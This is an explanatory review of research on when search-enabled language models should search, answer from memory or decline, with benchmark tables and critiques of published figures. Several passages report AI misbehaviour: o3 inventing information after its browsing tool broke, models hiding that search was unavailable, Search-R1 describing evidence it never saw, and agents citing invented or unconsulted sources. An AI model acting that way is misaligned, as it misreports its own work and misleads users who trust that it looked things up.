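Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October text with its predecessor and found the two "philosophically and practically similar". The version OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier, since replaced, shows in more detail how the company has approached the choice. In it, OpenAI told the model to fill gaps in its information from context or trusted outside sources, such as web pages, before asking the user. OpenAI also told it to be more careful when a wrong answer could cause serious harm, which amounts to raising *V*.

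That version ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, declining to answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Because declining ranks above a wrong answer, the agent has a third option besides searching and guessing. Suppose a right answer about the firm is worth 20 cents, a wrong one costs the user 20 cents and declining is worth nothing. A guess with a 40% chance of being right has an expected value of −4 cents, so an agent that can't search should decline. An answer after a search, with an 85% chance of being right, has an expected value of 14 cents before the cost of searching, which is 14 cents more than declining and 18 cents more than guessing.

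One of OpenAI's examples shows how hard it can be to judge p_memory. If a user asks for the MD5 hash of "hello" (a fixed string of characters computed from the word), the model may answer from memory because the hash appears in many programming tutorials, but if the user asks for the hash of "gremlin", it should express uncertainty and recommend a dedicated tool. The questions look almost identical, so a classifier that judged only their form could easily treat them alike.

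In another example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. OpenAI approved of an answer from a web search that gave about 6.97 million as of January 2025, citing the statistics site Worldometer. It disapproved of one that gave 6.11 million from the 2022 census, with the note "Knowledge is likely out of date". But the first figure is 14% higher, far more than a population normally grows in two or three years. The two numbers probably reflect different counting methods, and the website's more recent estimate isn't obviously more accurate than a national census.

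In the same document, OpenAI accepted an answer that listed the San Francisco Giants' players "as of August 2023", with no sign of a search, although a team's roster changes much faster than a country's population. OpenAI included that example to show how a model should interpret an ambiguous question, but a model that learned from both examples would get inconsistent guidance about when to search.

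Anthropic sets a similar general standard in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which says the model should acknowledge when it lacks knowledge and avoid expressing more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic's sample prompt for developers is closer to a search rule, since it tells Claude to search only when it can't answer confidently. That rule depends only on p_memory, so Claude would skip a search on a drug dose it was 95% sure of, even if the stakes justified one.

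Confidence is also a poor guide when a fact has changed since training. Claude's default rule works better here because it has Claude search for anything current or likely to change, such as the name of New York's mayor, even when Claude is almost certain of the answer.

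## How much searching improves factual answers

Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models to search when stored knowledge may be insufficient, on the assumption that searching will usually help. Kale tested this by asking the same four models the 783 older questions again, this time with search available. The prompt did not encourage the models to search, and they could make at most two searches per question.

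| Model | Right with search off | Right with search available | Gain in points | Net reduction in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 15.2 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 13.7 | 51% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 32.3 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 33.3 | 57% |

The two smaller models gained about twice as many points from search as the larger ones, mainly because they had more errors to correct. Search eliminated between half and two thirds of each model's wrong answers. GPT-5-mini with search beat GPT-5 without it by 9 points, so on these questions adding search helped more than using a bigger model.

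Both companies charge one cent per search. Haiku's 738 searches cost $7.38 and produced about 260 more right answers, so each extra right answer cost about 3 cents. GPT-5 made 801 searches but gained only about 120 right answers, at nearly 7 cents each, because it already answered more questions correctly without searching. These figures leave out the cost of processing the text that searches return. Either price is still low if a right answer is worth 20 cents more than a wrong one, as in the earlier example.

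### What a perfect chooser would have scored

Kale also compared Haiku's two answers to each question. Haiku searched on 681 of the 783 questions, with these results:

| | Right with search available | Wrong with search available |
|---|---|---|
| Right with search off | 210 | 33 |
| Wrong with search off | 295 | 143 |

Searching corrected 295 wrong answers and made 33 right answers wrong. Haiku answered the other 102 questions directly and got about 80 of them right. In total, it got 210 + 295 + 80 = 585 answers right, or 74.7%.

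If Haiku had kept its stored answer on the 33 questions where searching misled it, it would have answered 618 correctly, or 78.9%. Searching might also have corrected some of the 22 or so wrong answers that it gave without searching. Correcting all of them would have raised the total to 640, or about 82%.

Nobody ran Haiku with a forced search on every question, but the table allows a rough estimate. Searching corrected 67% of the answers that were wrong without it (295 of 438) and made 14% of the right ones wrong (33 of 243). At those rates, searching on the remaining 102 questions would have corrected about 15 answers and made about 11 right answers wrong.

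| Policy | Haiku's accuracy on the older questions |
|---|---|
| Never search | 41.4% |
| Self-selected search | 74.7% |
| Always search (estimate) | about 75% |
| Perfect choice of when to search | 79% to 82% |

Access to search raised Haiku's accuracy by 33 points, and choosing perfectly when to use it would have added another 4 to 7. When Haiku made that choice itself, it was no more accurate than when it searched every time, but it ran about 100 fewer searches. The largest group of errors, 143 questions or 18% of the total, would have stayed wrong under any policy because neither Haiku's stored knowledge nor its searches produced the answer.

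The count of 33 spoiled answers may be slightly too high, because Kale's matching may have rejected correct answers that Haiku copied from a web page in unusual wording, and a model sometimes answers differently when asked again. The paper has similar tables for the other three models, but the counts in them don't match the accuracies it reports, so this calculation is possible only for Haiku.

### Why more searches go with lower scores

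Haiku correctly answered 79% of the older questions when it didn't search, 78% when it searched once and 35% when it searched twice. The other models' scores also fell as the number of searches rose. Kale takes this as a sign that "unnecessary retrieval can harm performance", but the pattern would appear even if searching did no harm.

When the model chooses whether to search, it searches more on questions that are hard for it. With search off, Haiku correctly answered only 36% of the 681 questions it later chose to search on, compared with about 79% of the 102 it chose to answer directly. Searching raised accuracy on the first group to 74%, which was still lower than on the second.

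The same thing probably explains the low score after two searches. A model that finds the answer straight away has no reason to search again, so most second searches follow a first search that failed. Kale partly accepts this, and says that repeated searches often reflect a need the first search left unmet. To learn whether the second search helps or hurts, a researcher would have to run the same questions with the model limited to one search and with a second search allowed.

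The 33 spoiled answers are much better evidence of harm, because there Kale compares a question with itself.

### Facts that changed after training

For a second test, Kale rewrote some of the older questions to ask about the present. For example, the question about Company X in 2021 became "Who is the current CEO of Company X?" Kale kept only the new questions whose answers had changed since the models' training ended. The models answered the remaining 288 questions in August 2026.

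The models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of these questions and answered 61% to 71% correctly. They scored lower than on the older questions, but searching helped more. Every answer they gave without searching was wrong, so they would have scored about zero if they had never searched.

Kale then had a program search Google for every question and take the top two results, instead of letting the models decide whether to search. Each model summarised the titles and snippets, then answered from its summary with its own search tool switched off. GPT-5 scored 90.9% this way, compared with 71.4% when it ran its own searches, and the other three models improved by similar amounts.

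Part of that improvement comes simply from searching every time. GPT-5 searched on 92.1% of the questions and got 71.4% of all of them right, so it was right on 0.714 / 0.921 = 77.5% of those it searched. Had it searched on the rest and done equally well, it would have scored 77.5% overall. Missed searches therefore account for about 6 of the 19.5 points between its own searching and the program's. The same calculation for all four models gives:

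| Model | Model decided when to search | Program always searched | Gap in points | Due to missed searches | Due to other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 90.9% | 19.5 | 6.1 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.2% | 88.1% | 21.9 | 4.3 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.4% | 87.8% | 19.4 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.8% | 85.3% | 24.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 |

Search quality explains most of the gap for every model except GPT-5-mini. Forcing these models to search every time with their own tools would probably have gained them 4 to 10 points, and better search results would have helped most of them more.

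The questions favored the program, because Kale designed them so that a standard web search would give the answer in its first one or two results, and the program read exactly the first two. It would probably have done worse on questions that need a second query or a long document. The program and the models' tools also used different search systems, and Kale warns against treating the result as a controlled comparison of search quality. The Claude models used a March 2025 version of Anthropic's tool, which lacks the filtering that newer versions offer.

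### Where the searches went wrong

Two annotators looked at answers that were wrong despite a search and identified the earliest step that could explain the error.

Some wrong answers came from bad queries. When asked who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, one model searched for "OKF CEO", without the year, and answered Renata Avila, whose name it found on the foundation's Wikipedia page. The right answer was Pavel Richter. Other wrong answers came from good queries that led to an unsuitable source. A search for Mozambique's president in 1996 led to a *New York Times* article from 1975 about the country's first president, Samora Machel, and the model gave his name instead of Joaquim Chissano's. Occasionally a model found the right page but misread it. One searched for the host cities of the Summer Olympics, found the full list and answered that the latest Games were in Tokyo, when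 they were in Paris.

On the older questions, bad queries caused 50–60% of the errors, and misread evidence caused 11–17%. On the newer ones, poor sources caused about as many errors as bad queries, presumably because many web pages still gave the previous answer.

These shares are approximate. Kale reports that the annotators examined 150 wrong answers per model on the older questions, but GPT-5 gave only about 73 in total. Its shares for the newer questions also add up to 107%. The ranking is still plausible, since misread evidence came last for every model on both sets. It also fits Stanford HAI's test on the day's news, in which chatbots that found the right page almost always answered correctly.

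### Confidence after a search

On the older questions, each model also gave a confidence from 0 to 1 with each answer. Kale measured calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share that were right. If a model's confidence is 0.9 on 100 questions and it gets 80 right, that group is off by 0.10. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps over all groups, weighted by group size.

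| Model | Calibration error, search off | Calibration error, search available |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

The models were right more often when they could search, but their stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. Kale concludes that access to search makes models overconfident.

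Overconfidence alone can't explain GPT-5's reported calibration error of 0.17. GPT-5 was wrong on 9.3% of the questions when it could search. Even if it had claimed complete certainty every time, its calibration error would have been only 0.093, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Either GPT-5 was underconfident on many answers that were right, or Kale calculated the calibration error on a different set of answers from the accuracy. The figures for Claude Sonnet and GPT-5-mini have the same problem.

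*Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (2024) reported the opposite effect in an older system, a fact-checker built on GPT models. Web search made it less certain and better calibrated. The fact-checker judged whether statements were true, which often means weighing conflicting reports, whereas Kale's models usually had to give one name. Search may well affect confidence differently in the two tasks.

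### SimpleQA with and without browsing

AI companies run similar comparisons and publish some of them in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. One common test is SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions that OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) for models without web access and its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) for models with it. The last column is the remainder after subtracting right and wrong answers from the total.

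| Model | Web access | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | No | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| o3 | Yes | 95.4% | 4.6% | 0% |
| ChatGPT agent | Yes | 91.4% | 7.9% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | No | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| GPT-5 mini (thinking) | No | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | No | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Browsing cut o3's wrong answers on SimpleQA by 90%. That is a much larger improvement than GPT-5's on Kale's questions, partly because o3 answered only about half of the SimpleQA questions correctly without browsing. OpenAI published the two o3 scores three weeks apart and may have used slightly different versions of the model, but that could hardly explain a 41-point gap.

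SimpleQA's questions and answers are public, so some of the gain might come from models finding the test's published answers online. OpenAI warns in the same document that models with internet access can score well on other evaluations this way.

Without search, a model can give fewer wrong answers by declining more questions. GPT-5 mini had almost the same share of right answers as o4-mini but about a third as many wrong ones, because it declined about half of the questions. Browsing, by contrast, turned most of o3's wrong answers into right ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when neither could look anything up. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

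ChatGPT agent can do longer research than o3 but scored 4 points lower on SimpleQA. OpenAI investigated and found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible mistakes in the answer key, for example where Wikipedia may be inaccurate. At scores this high, an answer marked wrong may come from a better source than the test writers used, so SimpleQA is no longer much use for comparing search agents.

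### Longer answers and everyday questions

For longer answers, OpenAI measured the share of claims that were false. The prompts asked for biographies of notable people and for detailed answers about broad concepts or specific objects such as people or places. OpenAI's o3 model listed the claims in each answer and checked them on the web. The rates are in two charts that accompany the GPT-5 card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

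| False claims in answers about | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on | GPT-5 (thinking), browsing off | GPT-5 (thinking), browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Specific objects | 7.9% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Biographies | 24.2% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Browsing removed about three quarters of the false claims from both models' biographies, but only a quarter to a third from their answers about broad concepts. Biographies probably gained more because they are full of rare details, such as dates, employers and prizes.

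GPT-5 without browsing also made fewer false claims than o3 with it, although the two models answered about the same number of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory. A model can choose what to mention in a long answer, so GPT-5 may have avoided errors by leaving out uncertain details. Better training can therefore partly replace search in open-ended answers, but much less so in short factual questions, where the user has already chosen the detail.

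These test prompts are tidier than what people type. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that, on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, 4.5% of GPT-5's claims were wrong with browsing available, and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. For o3 the figures were 12.7% and 22%. The exact rates are uncertain because OpenAI's grader, a language model with web access, agreed with human judges on only 75% of claims.

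Samaa TV, a Pakistani news channel, reported that GPT-5.2's average hallucination rate fell from 10.9% to 5.8% with web access, a drop of a little under half. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a rate below 1% for the same model with browsing in five fields, including law, finance and current events. The two sets of figures must measure different things, perhaps responses containing an error in the first case and individual false claims in the second.

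Newer system cards are less helpful on this question. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers only conversations in which users had reported a factual error, and it doesn't compare results with browsing on and off. Astra made substantially fewer errors in those conversations than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the results don't show how much of the improvement came from better searching.

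OpenAI has also tested models on tasks that needed the web after breaking their browsing tool. In 2025, it classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% of GPT-5's. For example, o3 made up information it couldn't retrieve. In a similar test in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra to mention that search was unavailable. An invented answer does more damage when search fails than when it is switched off, because the user has reason to think the agent looked it up.

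### Which questions gain least

Searching can't improve an answer that is already right. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers* (2026), five models scored between 98.5% and 99.5% without searching on questions they could answer from stored knowledge. The radius of Earth is this kind of question, and so are most questions about popular subjects. Mallen and colleagues found that retrieval could lower accuracy on those subjects.

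On the same study's multiple-choice questions about things outside the models' stored knowledge, the benefit of searching depended heavily on the model. Accuracy rose from between 19% and 39% without search to 83% for GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Mistral Small and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained little or nothing. Some questions had no findable answer, such as one about "the article mentioned" that never named the article.

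Other questions need a search badly and still gain little from it. *Search From the Start* (2026) trained small models to search from the beginning of their training and tested them on FreshQA, a set of 500 questions sorted by how quickly the answer changes. This is how a version with 1.4 billion parameters compared with a standard model of the same size, which got no benefit from search:

| Type of question | Standard model | Model trained to search |
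|---|---|---|
| Answer never changes | 17.6% | 42.6% |
| Answer changes slowly | 6.1% | 22.2% |
| Answer changes fast | 5.3% | 9.1% |
| Question assumes something false | 0.0% | 4.8% |

The model gained 25 points on facts that never change but only about 4 on facts that change fast, and the smaller gain could be chance. Almost any page on the subject can supply a permanent fact, but most pages about a fast-changing fact are already out of date. Commercial agents handle recent facts much better, but they also struggled with false premises in Stanford HAI's test. A query based on a false assumption tends to find pages about something similar, and the agent has to notice that none of them describes what the user asked about.

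## Whether a model can tell when to search and when to decline

Some questions have no answer to find, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. A good agent says that nobody knows yet, and no search can improve on that. An agent that chooses when to search must therefore judge whether a search would help and whether to answer at all. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*.

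### Declining with and without search

The researchers assembled 1,188 questions, of which 594 were unanswerable. Of these, 146 asked about something unknown, such as a future event, and 192 assumed something false, like "How many eggs do tigers lay?" The other 256 left out information the agent needed, such as whether "What is the capital of Georgia?" refers to the country or the US state. The researchers matched the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar meaning and length, so that a model couldn't identify them by their style.

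Nine models responded to every question with search off, then with the option to search a copy of Wikipedia up to ten times. A language model graded the responses and counted a model as declining if it said it didn't know, pointed out a false assumption or asked for clarification.

With search available, the models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues describe these relative changes as a 24.0% improvement and a 12.8% decline. The differences are 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points.

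Most of the fall in declining comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, or about 2.5 points. (The paper's starting average of 54.7% is also about a point higher than the average of the nine scores it lists.) Leaving out Hermes3-3B, the results by type of question are:

| Unanswerable question | Correctly declined, search off | Correctly declined, search available |
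|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| False assumption | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| Missing information | 27.1% | 23.2% |

Seven of the eight models declined less often when they could search, so the effect is probably real, but it is small. The models' readiness to answer incomplete questions is a much larger problem, and it also occurs without search.

The paper's examples show how a retrieved page can lead a model to answer. When asked to list two dragons that a cotton rat can eat, GPT-4o-mini said without search that dragons are mythical. With search, it found the Australian and Chinese water dragons, which are real lizards, and listed them as animals that eat cotton rats. When asked "Who was playing when the shooting started?", Llama-3.2-3B first asked which shooting the user meant. After one search, it described a 2004 nightclub shooting in Ohio.

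### What unnecessary searches cost

Xie and colleagues measure efficiency by tokens per correctness (TPC), where a token is a word or part of a word. For a set of questions,

TPC = total of (*g* + 0.25*x* + 500*s*) ÷ number of correct responses

Here *g* is the number of tokens the model writes for a question, *x* the number it reads and *s* the number of searches it runs. A response is correct if it gives the right answer to an answerable question or declines an unanswerable one. If an agent writes 200 tokens, reads 1,200 and searches once, its weighted total is 200 + 300 + 500 = 1,000. If 70% of its responses are correct, its TPC is about 1,430.

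The average TPC of the nine models doubled from 382 to 765 when they could search. The true increase is probably much larger, because the researchers seem to have miscalculated the price of a search. They count each search as 500 tokens, but at the prices they cite, $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million tokens written, one search costs as much as writing about 8,300 tokens.

A higher TPC doesn't prove that the extra searches were wasteful, since an agent that never searches could have the lowest TPC and still get many more questions wrong. Looking at what each additional search achieves is more useful. Letting o4-mini run up to three searches per question raised its overall accuracy from 57.4% to 60.9%. Raising the limit to 19 nearly doubled its TPC, from 4,661 to 9,120, and accuracy fell slightly to 60.1%.

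To estimate how many searches were unnecessary, the researchers took questions that six of the models had handled correctly and made each model respond again with fewer of its searches. The models had averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough. That is about 70% more than they needed, but only about one unnecessary search for every four questions.

An agent could not have avoided all of these searches, because the minimum number needed is known only afterwards and a lucky guess counts as needing no search. The estimate also leaves out every question the model got wrong, including any where it should have searched but didn't, as happened in Kale's test of recent facts.

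Going from low to high reasoning effort nearly tripled o4-mini's TPC, from 517 to 1,492, without making the model noticeably better. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by half a point and correct refusals fell by about one point, but both changes could be due to chance. OpenAI's deep research version of o4-mini had a TPC of about 38,900, 221 times that of GPT-4o-mini without search.

### Telling a model that it may decline

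Xie and colleagues tried four remedies on six models with search. The simplest was to say in the prompt that the question might be unanswerable.

| Remedy | Right on answerable questions | Correctly declined | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Say the question may be unanswerable | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Say so and give examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Ask the model to judge answerability first | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
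| Add documents saying the information is unavailable | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

The three changes to the prompt raised correct refusals by 10 to 13 points, several times the drop that search had caused, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 to 1.8 points. If a right answer and a correct refusal are equally valuable, the simplest instruction is worth using when more than about 13% of users' questions are unanswerable. The benefit of giving examples may be smaller in practice, because one of them, about the US president in 2050, closely resembled the test's questions about the future.

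Earlier turns in a conversation have a similar influence. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini conversations of up to nine turns that all ended with the same question. When the earlier questions were all answerable, the model became less likely to decline an unanswerable one at the end. When they were all unanswerable, it declined about as often as before, or slightly more. In both cases, TPC rose as the conversation got longer.

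### Pages that say nobody knows

The pages a model finds also seem to affect whether it declines. For each unanswerable question, Xie and colleagues had a language model check whether the retrieved pages indicated that the question couldn't be answered. When all of the pages did, the six models declined 89% to 99% of the time, compared with 16% to 20% when none of the pages did. Pages indicating that a question couldn't be answered made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved for these questions, since people mostly write about what is known.

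This doesn't prove that the pages caused the refusals. A question with many pages saying that nobody knows the answer is likely to be a famous mystery, which a model might decline anyway. The researchers tested for a causal effect directly by adding the documents in the last row of the table to the collection, ten per question. Correct refusals rose by only 3.6 points. The researchers suspect that the search engine ranked the new documents too low for many of them to reach the models.

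Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, avoided this problem by having the search tool report failed searches. For 557 questions, they removed the passages containing the answers from a Wikipedia index. An ordinary search tool still returned the closest passages it could find, and the models often copied a wrong answer from one. In another condition, the tool returned a message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information.

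With that message, two Qwen3 models declined 97% of the time instead of 23%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 57% of the time instead of 28%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined about 3% of the time instead of 1%, and answered from stored knowledge, getting 39% of the questions right.

Instructing Sonnet and Opus to answer "unknown" when they had no supporting evidence worked better, raising their refusals to 17%. But most of Opus's new refusals replaced right answers. The share of questions it answered correctly from stored knowledge fell by about 16 points, while the share it answered wrongly fell by only 4 points. Opus had no evidence for those answers, so it was following the instruction. This might suit a user who wants every answer supported, but a user who only wants correct answers would be worse off.

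A search tool also has to detect when it has failed. The detector that caught the most failures used a language model to check each passage. It reported a failure on 61% to 71% of the unanswerable questions, but also on 28% to 36% of the answerable ones. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, a 2025 paper, reports that models make a similar error. When they saw only irrelevant documents, they tended to refuse questions they could have answered correctly.

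### When a page has part of the answer

Many pages are relevant to a question without answering it. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. For example, if a user asks what country Ali lives in, the text "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because Paris could be the one in France or the one in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

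One study used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. When the text was insufficient, the models tested generally gave wrong answers more often than they declined, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined more than the others.

Models also declined less often when they had retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell from 84% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34% to 31% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text at all makes a model more confident. These figures alone don't show that retrieval did harm, because a model should decline less when the text supplies the answer. The wrong answers models gave when the text was insufficient are better evidence of harm.

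An agent that declined whenever the text was insufficient would lose many right answers, because the leading models were right on 35% to 62% of those questions. Often they could answer without the text, or could supply the one fact it left out. The researchers instead trained a small program to combine the sufficiency label with the model's confidence, and had the agent decline when the combined score was too low. This raised accuracy on the questions the agent did answer by 2% to 10%.

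### Recognising a failed search without acting on it

An agent may keep searching even when it can identify its search results as useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replaced search results with paragraphs from unrelated questions and asked the models, separately from the main conversation, whether each result was useful. The models rated these paragraphs useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they generally kept searching until they had used all eight permitted actions.

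Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right. In many cases it could already give the right answer but kept searching for a page to confirm it.

Writing the stopping rule into the prompt helped only partly. A program that enforced the rule improved every model's success when search was failing. After five useless results, it allowed the agent only to answer. Telling the smaller models how many actions they had left sometimes worked as well, but they then usually waited until their last action to answer.

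Training probably contributes to this behaviour. According to *BAPO* (2026), search agents trained by reinforcement learning almost never admit that they don't know, and become worse at recognising their limits. If only right answers are rewarded, a model does at least as well by guessing as by declining. In the test by Chandradevan and colleagues, Search-R1, which was trained with this kind of reward, declined less than 1% of the time after the tool reported failure. In 72% of its wrong answers in that test, its reasoning described finding something it had never seen.

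*SAAS* (2026) proposes a training method that discourages unnecessary searches. Models trained this way still searched on 60.6% of the questions whose answers they already knew. That was 39.4% lower than for models trained only on final answers, which implies that those models searched on every such question.

### Does choosing beat always searching at equal cost?

So far, no method has reliably done better than always searching at the same cost. Sparrow's choices about when to use evidence matched its raters' judgments more than 90% of the time, but that doesn't show that choosing gave better answers at the same cost.

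The broadest comparison, *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025), tested 35 ways of deciding when to search, all with Llama 3.1 8B, on 500 questions from each of six datasets. Eight were recently published systems, including FLARE and Adaptive-RAG. The other 27 were simple measures of uncertainty, such as how much a model's answers to the same question vary over several attempts.

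| Test | Never search | Always search | Best simple measure | Searches per question, best simple measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 0.81 |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.8% | 0.96 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 66.2% | 0.28 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 0.98 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% | 0.99 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.4% | 0.99 |

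The simple measures did about as well as the elaborate systems on questions that needed one fact, and used much less computation. One elaborate system called the language model 55 times per question on Natural Questions and scored slightly lower than always searching. Some other elaborate systems did better on questions that needed several facts, but they also searched several times per question.

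The best simple measure beat always searching by 1.6 points or less on five of the six tests, which could easily be chance with 500 questions. The researchers also picked the best measure for each test after seeing the results. The lead was 5 points on the sixth test, TriviaQA, where always searching did worse than never searching. On most of the tests, the method also needed almost twice as many calls to the model, because the model had to draft an answer before deciding whether to search.

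Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, found much the same with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model drafted an answer and stated its confidence, and a program retrieved passages if the confidence was below a threshold. This method averaged 48.3 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference answers, compared with 46.7 for always searching and 40.1 for never searching. It retrieved 20% fewer passages than always searching but used 28% more tokens.

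The researchers compared the method with always searching in 18 combinations of model and test. Only three differences were statistically significant, two in favour of the method and one in favour of always searching. In one of the two, GPT-5.5 gained 3.4 points on Natural Questions. It still searched on 98.8% of the questions, so skipping the search on the other 1.2% could account for at most 1.2 points of that gain. The extra drafting step or a difference in the prompts may explain the rest.

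*Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) shows how much a model could gain by choosing when to search. A model that made this choice perfectly would beat always searching only on questions where searching turns a right answer wrong, and would beat never searching only on questions where searching turns a wrong answer right. Its accuracy would therefore exceed that of the better policy by whichever of these two shares of questions is smaller.

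In experiments, two Qwen3 models chose how many passages to read according to their confidence in a first draft. The experiments compared this policy with the best one that ignored the question and read either a fixed or a random number of passages. The first comparison limited both policies to an average of two passages per question, and the second gave them equal running time.

| Test and model | Searched in | Gain with the same passage limit, in points | Gain at equal time, in points |
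|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B | Small collections | +1.1 | −3.0 |
| Natural Questions, 8B | Small collections | +0.2 | −3.3 |
| MS MARCO, 8B | Small collections | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| TriviaQA, 8B | Wikipedia | +5.1 | +4.4 |
| Natural Questions, 8B | Wikipedia | +0.6 | −2.7 |
| TriviaQA, 32B | Wikipedia | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Natural Questions, 32B | Wikipedia | +3.5 | +3.2 |

The small collections usually contained the answer, and reading five passages from them turned only 2% to 4% of answers from right to wrong. Wikipedia passages did so for 8% to 16% of answers, so there was more to gain from skipping some searches. The 32B model's gain on Natural Questions is less certain than it looks, because with the same passage limit it shrank from 3.5 points to 0.6 when the researchers required an exact match with the reference answer.

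Choosing helped more consistently when the agent was limited to an average of half a passage per question, too little to search every time. It beat the best simple policy in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. But four of those gains became losses once the researchers counted the time spent on the first draft, which took nearly as long as answering with one passage. To run faster than an agent that always read one passage, the choosing agent would have had to skip 73% to 96% of its searches. A commercial agent that decides whether to search as it begins its reply doesn't need a separate draft, so choosing should take less time, but Dong and colleagues did not test such an agent.

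## Whether the cited pages support the claims

An agent that always searches gives the user a page for checking every factual answer. Accuracy scores don't measure this advantage. The page helps only if it supports the agent's claim, and researchers who follow the links often find that it doesn't.

### Invented sources, unsupported claims and citations added afterwards

The agent sometimes cites a page that doesn't exist. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) describes a test in which researchers gave AI search tools an excerpt from a news article and asked for the article's web address. The tools made up some of the links.

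In other cases the source exists but doesn't contain the claim. In an example from *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, for the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". But OpenAI's researchers had required questions whose answers should not change over time.

An agent can also cite a page that does contain the claim but had no influence on the answer. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model may write "Berlin" from stored knowledge, then look for a passage that mentions Berlin and cite it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved text.)

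A user can discover an invented link by clicking on it, but has to read the page, sometimes all of it, to discover that a claim is unsupported. Comparing the answer with the page can't reveal post-rationalization, where the model cites a page it didn't use to write the answer, because the citation looks the same either way.

### How HALLUHARD checks citations

Fan and colleagues wanted a test that, unlike SimpleQA, would stay difficult for models with web search. They assembled 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One law question is whether a court should admit testimony about a mechanic's travel plans. Half of the questions about research papers come from papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half from papers with 5 to 30.

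After each answer, a second language model played the user and asked a follow-up question, so each conversation had three turns. Every question came with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of law, research and medicine, and sampled five claims from each answer, for up to 1,500 claims per subject for each model. An automatic judge built on GPT-5-mini searched for each cited source and downloaded web pages and PDFs. It then checked whether the source was real and correctly described, and whether it supported the claim. A claim had to pass both checks.

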